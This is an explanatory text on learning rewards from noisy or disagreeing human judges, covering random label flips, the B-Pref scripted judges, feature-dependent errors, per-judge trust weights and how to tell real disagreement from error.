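A poker player who calls her opponent's bet may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. These rewards are exact opposites, but either could explain the call. If an observer could read her decision procedure as a program, the first version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above half. The second would estimate it from his behaviour and call if it was below half.

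This works only if the observer knows what the parts of the program mean. With a human brain, the observer would have to know which activity represents "my chance of winning", and Armstrong and Mindermann don't claim to have solved this. An observer could also watch the player when she knows her opponent's cards, but to infer her goals from those games, the observer must already assume that she pursues her goals sensibly.

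A home robot can simply ask its teacher whether they meant to carry the mug over the laptop. The answer would distinguish many clumsy teachers, including those whose controls fail the same way every time, from teachers with unusual preferences. The robot would still have to assume that the teacher understands the question and usually answers truthfully.

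## Comparisons from unreliable judges

Someone who can't steer a robot carrying a mug around a laptop can usually still watch two attempts on video and tell which was better. Asking for comparisons avoids the errors that come from using the controls. Developers also use comparisons to teach language models which answers people prefer. But a judge, meaning a teacher who only compares, can still miss something in a video, lose interest or press the wrong button. Two judges may also give different answers and both be right about what they want.

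### What random flips do

Suppose a judge would pick A over B with probability $p$, but gives the opposite answer by accident on a share $\varepsilon$ of all comparisons, whatever the options are. The learner then sees the answer "A" with probability

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big).$$

For $p = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this gives 0.74. A learner that uses the Bradley-Terry formula with $\beta = 1$ takes the log-odds as the reward gap between the options, so the gap it infers falls from 2.20 to 1.05. A still has the higher inferred reward because, as the second form of the equation shows, flips move every probability towards one half but not past it as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5.

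At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the answers contain no information, and above that the order reverses. A judge who flips 90% of answers picks A only 18% of the time in this example. A learner given this flip rate can reverse the answers and learn as much as from a judge who flips 10%.

Flips shrink large gaps by a larger factor than small ones. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, no inferred gap can exceed 1.39, however strong the preference. Suppose keeping a mug upright is worth 4.4 to the judge and going around the laptop is worth 2.2. From comparisons that differ in only one of these, the learner infers 1.34 and 1.05. Both have the right sign, but keeping the mug upright now seems only 1.3 times as important as avoiding the laptop, instead of twice as important. The robot may later have to choose between a path that keeps the mug fully upright but crosses the laptop and one that avoids the laptop but keeps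 the mug only 40% upright. The judge would value these paths at 4.4 and 4.0, but the robot scores them at 1.3 and 1.6 and wrongly picks the second. A low $\beta$ would not cause this mistake, because it shrinks every gap by the same factor.

A learner that knows $\varepsilon$ can undo the distortion by calculating $p = (p' - \varepsilon)/(1 - 2\varepsilon)$, but it still needs more answers than it would without flips. For close comparisons, it needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many, which is 2.8 times at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times at 40%.

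### Scripted judges

Human judges are slow, and nobody knows their true reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, therefore wrote a set of simulated judges that researchers still use to test learning from comparisons. Each one watches two short clips of a robot, knows the true reward, and departs from perfect judgement in at most one way:

| Judge | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with more reward |
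| Stochastic | Follows the noisy-choice model with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Flips 10% of the Oracle's answers |
| Skip | Declines to answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Reports a tie if the rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip |

For the Myopic judge, a moment ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as the last one.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot arm tasks, all in simulation. The algorithms alternate between learning a reward from the judges' answers and practising to maximise it. The scores measure the resulting behaviour, not the accuracy of the learned reward. Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal judges, but often badly with the Mistake and Stochastic judges. On the harder walking task, Skip and Equal were more useful than the Oracle, which has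 to pick a winner every time.

A flip rate of 10% does so much damage even though the order survives, partly because the formula describes what happens over many answers, and a robot usually gets only one answer to each question. A single wrong answer can also weigh heavily in training. If the learned rewards of two clips differ by 5, an answer that contradicts them adds about 5 to the loss, compared with 0.8 if they differ by 0.2. The Mistake judge is as likely to err when one robot is walking and the other has fallen over as when the clips are almost the same.

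The Stochastic judge, which errs mostly on close pairs, probably led to poor results because its answers contain less information and the number of questions was limited. A wrong model of the judge can't explain the results, because the judge follows the same formula that the learner assumes.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that any single scripted judge may fail to match how people behave, and they suggest combining several flaws. Even a combination would leave out much of what makes human judges difficult. The scripted judges never get tired or overlook an object, and they all share one true reward, so they can't represent people who want different things.

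### Mistakes that depend on what is compared

Suppose a person judges 1,000 pairs of trips, and in 100 of them the robot's arm hides the laptop from the camera. In those 100, the person prefers the shorter path without realising that it passes over the laptop. They judge the rest correctly. If the errors were random, an overall error rate of 10% would leave every preference in the right order. But the person is wrong whenever the arm hides the laptop and right otherwise, so a learner that can tell the scenes apart will infer that the person likes paths over a laptop when the arm hides it.

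*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* describes such errors by replacing the constant $\varepsilon$ in the flip formula with a function of the two movements. Its simulated judges make mistakes on different kinds of pairs: those with similar movements, those that differ greatly in how hard the joints push, those whose rewards the learner can barely distinguish, or mixtures of these.

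The main experiments used three simulated walking and running robots and RIME, an algorithm that Cheng and colleagues designed in 2024 to cope with random flips. RIME trusts answers that fit the reward learned so far and reverses some of those that contradict it. The table gives the average true reward the robots earned when 30% of the answers were wrong:

| Which answers were wrong | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
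|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Different joint effort | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Learner unsure | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Learner unsure, similar movements | 369 | 295 | 156 |
| Learner unsure, different joint effort | 338 | 403 | 130 |

The paper emphasises that, when 10% of answers were wrong, errors that depend on the movements were harder for RIME than random flips 83% of the time. Its published averages give the same figure, 20 of 24 cases, if errors designed to fool RIME are included. The count is 11 of 24 at an error rate of 20%, 18 at 30% and 16 at 40%. The robot mattered more than the error rate. Random flips were easier in 30 of 32 cases for HalfCheetah but in only 11 of 32 for Walker. Each average comes from five runs that often differed by a hundred points or more, so many of the differences between averages could be due to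 chance.

Errors in comparing similar movements did relatively little harm in two of the three environments, even at high error rates. According to the paper, this is because similar movements usually have similar rewards, so confusing them doesn't mislead the learner much.

Some of these judges are also wrong more often than a confused person would be. Someone who can't tell two movements apart should still be right about half the time, but the judge that errs when the learner is uncertain gets every one of those pairs wrong. To do this, a person would have to know both the right answer and what the learner currently predicts. The poor results with this judge therefore show a weakness of RIME, but ordinary confusion would not necessarily expose it.

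The paper also compared RIME with three algorithms that have no step for removing errors, and reports that RIME came first in 6% of cases for HalfCheetah, 37% for Walker and 44% for Quadruped. If all four algorithms were equally good, each would come first 25% of the time. RIME came first more often than that on Walker and Quadruped, but was clearly a poor choice for HalfCheetah.

The paper then used three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that accepts both images and text, as judges. In a game of balancing a pole on a cart, the smallest model was wrong about 45.8% of the pairs. A policy trained on its answers still scored −201 (higher is better), compared with −2,237 for a policy trained on labels with the same share flipped at random. Most of the model's mistakes were about nearly identical images, so its answers were still useful for the pairs that mattered.

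The two larger models were wrong about 7.0% and 0.8% of the pairs, and random flips led to slightly better scores than these models' own errors. In a harder task, in which a robot arm pushes a ball into a goal, the three models were wrong about 30% to 46% of the pairs, and no policy learned the task. The goal sometimes hid most of the ball, which could mislead a person too. So the evidence that a language model's mistakes are less harmful than random ones comes mainly from one small model on one simple game.

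### Learning whom to trust

With several judges, a learner can use the identity of the person who gave each answer. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each judge $k$ a trust weight $\alpha_k$:

$$P_k(A) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\alpha_k\,[r(A) - r(B)]\big)}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a separate weight $\beta$ for each judge, except that $\beta$ can be negative. Training adjusts the weights and the reward together. A judge's weight rises if their answers fit the current reward, moves towards zero if the answers look random, and becomes negative if they consistently contradict the reward. When a judge's weight is negative, the learner reverses their answers.

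The judges' answers can't determine whether the reward or its negative is correct, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility argument, so Hosseini and colleagues let the majority decide. They start with equal weights and a reward of zero everywhere, so each judge has the same influence on the first update.

They tested this without a robot, using simulated judges with a known reward. The table shows how often the learned reward pointed the right way (a correlation with the true reward above 0.5) in 200 runs:

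| Judges | Reward starts at zero | Reward starts at large random values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten judges, the zero start gave the right direction in about 99% of runs whenever reliable judges outnumbered reversed ones. The learner mostly ignored judges who reversed their answers only some of the time, giving them weights near zero or slightly above it.

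The researchers then trained simulated robots with three reliable judges and one reversed judge. Pooling their answers is equivalent to a flip rate of 25%, so a learner should still recover the right order given enough data. In practice, a robot arm learning to sweep an object into a target almost never succeeded when trained on pooled answers. With trust weights it succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for an arm trained on the true reward. RIME's success rate was about half that of the trust weights. When the fourth judge answered at random instead, every method learned something and the differences between methods were smaller.

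A reversed judge can be more useful than a random one. In a walking task with two reliable judges and two random ones, the robot scored 533 after 500 comparisons when the fifth judge was reversed and 263 when the fifth was also random. The advantage disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

Each of these simulated judges was consistently reliable, random or reversed. A real person is more likely to be good at judging some things and bad at others, like the judge who can't see the laptop behind the arm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that a single reliability number per person can't capture this. Hosseini and colleagues leave situation-dependent trust to future work.

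Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, vary the reward model with the movement instead of estimating a weight for each person. Their network contains four reward models and a component that sets how much each one counts for each movement. They trained it on comparisons from real people, 100 of them for the walking and maze tasks and 10 for the robot arm tasks, and measured how well robots behaved with the learned rewards.

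| Tasks | One reward model | Mixture of four |
|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (normalised score) | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| Mazes (normalised score) | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Robot arm (success rate) | 73.4% | 74.6% |

When the researchers flipped a further 30% of the answers in the walking tasks, the mixture kept 88% of its score and the single model kept 74%. They also varied the number of people while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. The two models did about equally well with ten people, but the single model did much worse with 100. This suggests the mixture's advantage doesn't come simply from its larger network.

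Yuan and colleagues interpret the four models as capturing different people's criteria. But the network has no information about who gave each answer, and it assigns each movement a single score, so the mixture can't represent both views when one person likes a fast movement and another dislikes it. It may still help by applying different criteria to different movements.

### Choosing whom to ask

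If the robot can choose its judge, the most reliable one isn't always the most informative. Suppose it can ask a careful judge with a $\beta$ of 5 or a careless one with a $\beta$ of 1. The table shows how many bits of information one answer is worth, for two questions that each have two equally likely answers:

| What the robot wants to know | Careful judge | Careless judge |
|---|---|---|
| Is A better than B by 1, or B better than A by 1? | 0.94 | 0.16 |
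| Is A better than B by 1 or by 2? | 0.003 | 0.026 |

The careful judge is far better for learning which option is preferable, but the careless judge is about eight times as informative about how much better that option is, because the frequency of mistakes indicates the size of the gap, as in the work of Chan and colleagues.

Hosseini and colleagues describe two methods for choosing among teachers. Barnett and colleagues (2023) assume that the robot already knows each teacher's $\beta$ and have it ask the teacher whose answer would be most valuable. Freedman and colleagues (2026) also let the robot learn about the teachers as it goes. Choosing a teacher complements choosing a question, such as one about a feature that the teacher neglected. A robot that does both would still need a good estimate of $\beta$. If it mistakes a careful teacher for a careless one, it will read their consistent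 answers as evidence of a large gap between the options.

### Experts and crowds judging text

Creative writing is a useful test of whether ordinary judges are just noisier than experts. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with Master of Fine Arts (MFA) training and 516 college-educated general readers made 10,920 comparisons of human and AI writing. When the AI models worked from a prompt without extra training, the MFA-trained readers strongly preferred the human texts. The general readers had no significant preference on style (odds ratio 1.06, p = .50), but they preferred the AI texts for quality (odds ratio 1.82, 95% interval 1.53 to 2.15).

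The general readers also agreed with one another much less than the MFA-trained readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the general readers' agreement on quality was 0.08 and the MFA-trained readers' was 0.41. If each pair of texts had one right answer and readers erred at random, this would mean the general readers were right about 64% of the time and the MFA-trained readers about 82%.

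But random errors can't explain the results, because a flip rate of 36% would weaken a preference for human writing but not reverse it. The two groups must therefore differ systematically. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), which studied the features of a text that predict readers' choices, supports this. A group made up mainly of lay readers favoured readable texts with rich sentence structure, while the group that contained more experts gave more weight to features such as thematic variety. Neither study shows that the general readers were wrong. Which group's judgements are more useful to a company depends on whether it wants its model to please the public or impress literary editors.

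When there are no expert answers to check against, researchers can estimate annotators' reliability from how they agree with one another. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) assume that each comparison has a hidden true answer, which is A, B or a tie. Their method estimates the true answers, then calculates how often each annotator chooses A, B or a tie for each possible true answer. It uses these rates to improve its estimates and repeats the process until the results settle.

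For example, suppose two annotators who are right 90% of the time choose A, and three who answer at random choose B. With equal starting odds and no ties, the method favours A by 81 to 1, whereas a majority vote would choose B.

The method then gives more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. It measures agreement by adding up the annotators' reliabilities, so in the example A gets 55% of the total and B gets 45%. The method therefore treats the comparison as almost maximally contested, even though A is almost certainly right according to the first step. The formula also gives a contested comparison at least half the weight of a unanimous one. Huang and colleagues report better results than standard training on language-model benchmarks, but these benchmarks don't measure the accuracy of the estimated reliabilities.

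*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assumes that a comparison of texts usually has no true answer, because people may legitimately prefer different things. It proposes checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves, rather than whether they agree with experts, as is usual. If someone with a firm preference flips 10% of their answers at random, two of their answers to the same question will match 82% of the time, and if they flip 20%, 68% of the time. This check can expose careless annotators without penalising unusual tastes, but an annotator who always picks the longer text without reading either would get a perfect score.

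### Error or disagreement?

Suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer A and 40 prefer B, and each answers in line with their own preference 90% of the time. The share of answers for A is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%. The share would be the same if all 100 people preferred A, answered in line with that preference 90% of the time, and then had 40% of their answers flipped at random. A minority of size $\varepsilon$ with the opposite preference has the same effect on pooled answers as a flip rate of $\varepsilon$.

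Averaging gives "A is slightly better" both when everyone prefers A but some answers are errors and when 40 people actually prefer B. It removes the errors in the first case, but discards those 40 people's preference in the second. Collecting more answers doesn't help, because both cases produce the same percentage however many people respond.

Asking each person the same question twice helps distinguish real disagreement from noisy answers. People with a real disagreement would repeat their answer 82% of the time, while people who share a preference but flip 40% of their answers would repeat it only 51% of the time. The researchers would have to disguise or delay the second question so that people don't just recall their first answer.

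Repeating a comparison doesn't show whether someone has a different preference or is making a consistent mistake. The person who couldn't see the laptop would choose the path that passes over it both times. Showing them the same trips from another angle would be a better test, since someone who had overlooked the laptop should change their answer and someone who doesn't mind coffee above it should not.

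Methods that estimate reliability from agreement can treat a minority worse than averaging does. If three people want a robot to move quickly and one wants it to move slowly, the method of Hosseini and colleagues will give the fourth person a negative trust weight, so the learner will count each of their requests for slower movement as a vote for faster movement. The method of Huang and colleagues can do the same. If an annotator usually picks B when the estimated truth is A, their choice of B counts as evidence for A. Huang and colleagues say they don't intend the hidden answer as a single objective truth, but their calculation treats it as one.

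Whether a dissenting answer counts as an error also depends on the annotators' job. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) discusses InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human comparisons in 2022. Its designers wanted annotators to apply the designers' preferences and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Disagreement with the designers is a reasonable measure of error for that purpose, but the same filter would be a poor way to find out what the public wants.

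*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes answer without having any view about the two texts, or form one only because they were asked. Such answers may not be errors, but averaging them can't recover a preference that nobody held. Using expert annotators doesn't remove the difficulty. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats disagreement among experts as something to study rather than remove from the data.

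One alternative to a single average is to learn a few rewards, one for each group of people with similar preferences. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), each user labels movements as good or bad. The method assigns users to groups, learns a reward for each group, and reassigns anyone whose labels fit another group better. People in the same group can then compensate for each other's random errors without outvoting people who want something else.

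The experiment used 30 scripted users who gave different weights to three features, such as stability and speed. With 50 labels per user and five groups, the method's groups matched the users' true preferences much better than those from the best competing method (0.54 against 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1). With two groups, the difference was small (0.64 against 0.62).

The researchers also measured how well the resulting behaviour satisfied the users. Without label errors, learning three or five rewards for groups of users worked better than learning one for everybody or one for each user, on average and for the least satisfied 30% of users. This remained largely true when they changed 16% or 28% of the labels using errors adapted from B-Pref. A separate reward for each user did worse because 50 to 100 labels per person were too few to learn from. However, the developer has to choose the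 number of groups in advance, and a person with a rare preference may end up in a group that wants something else.
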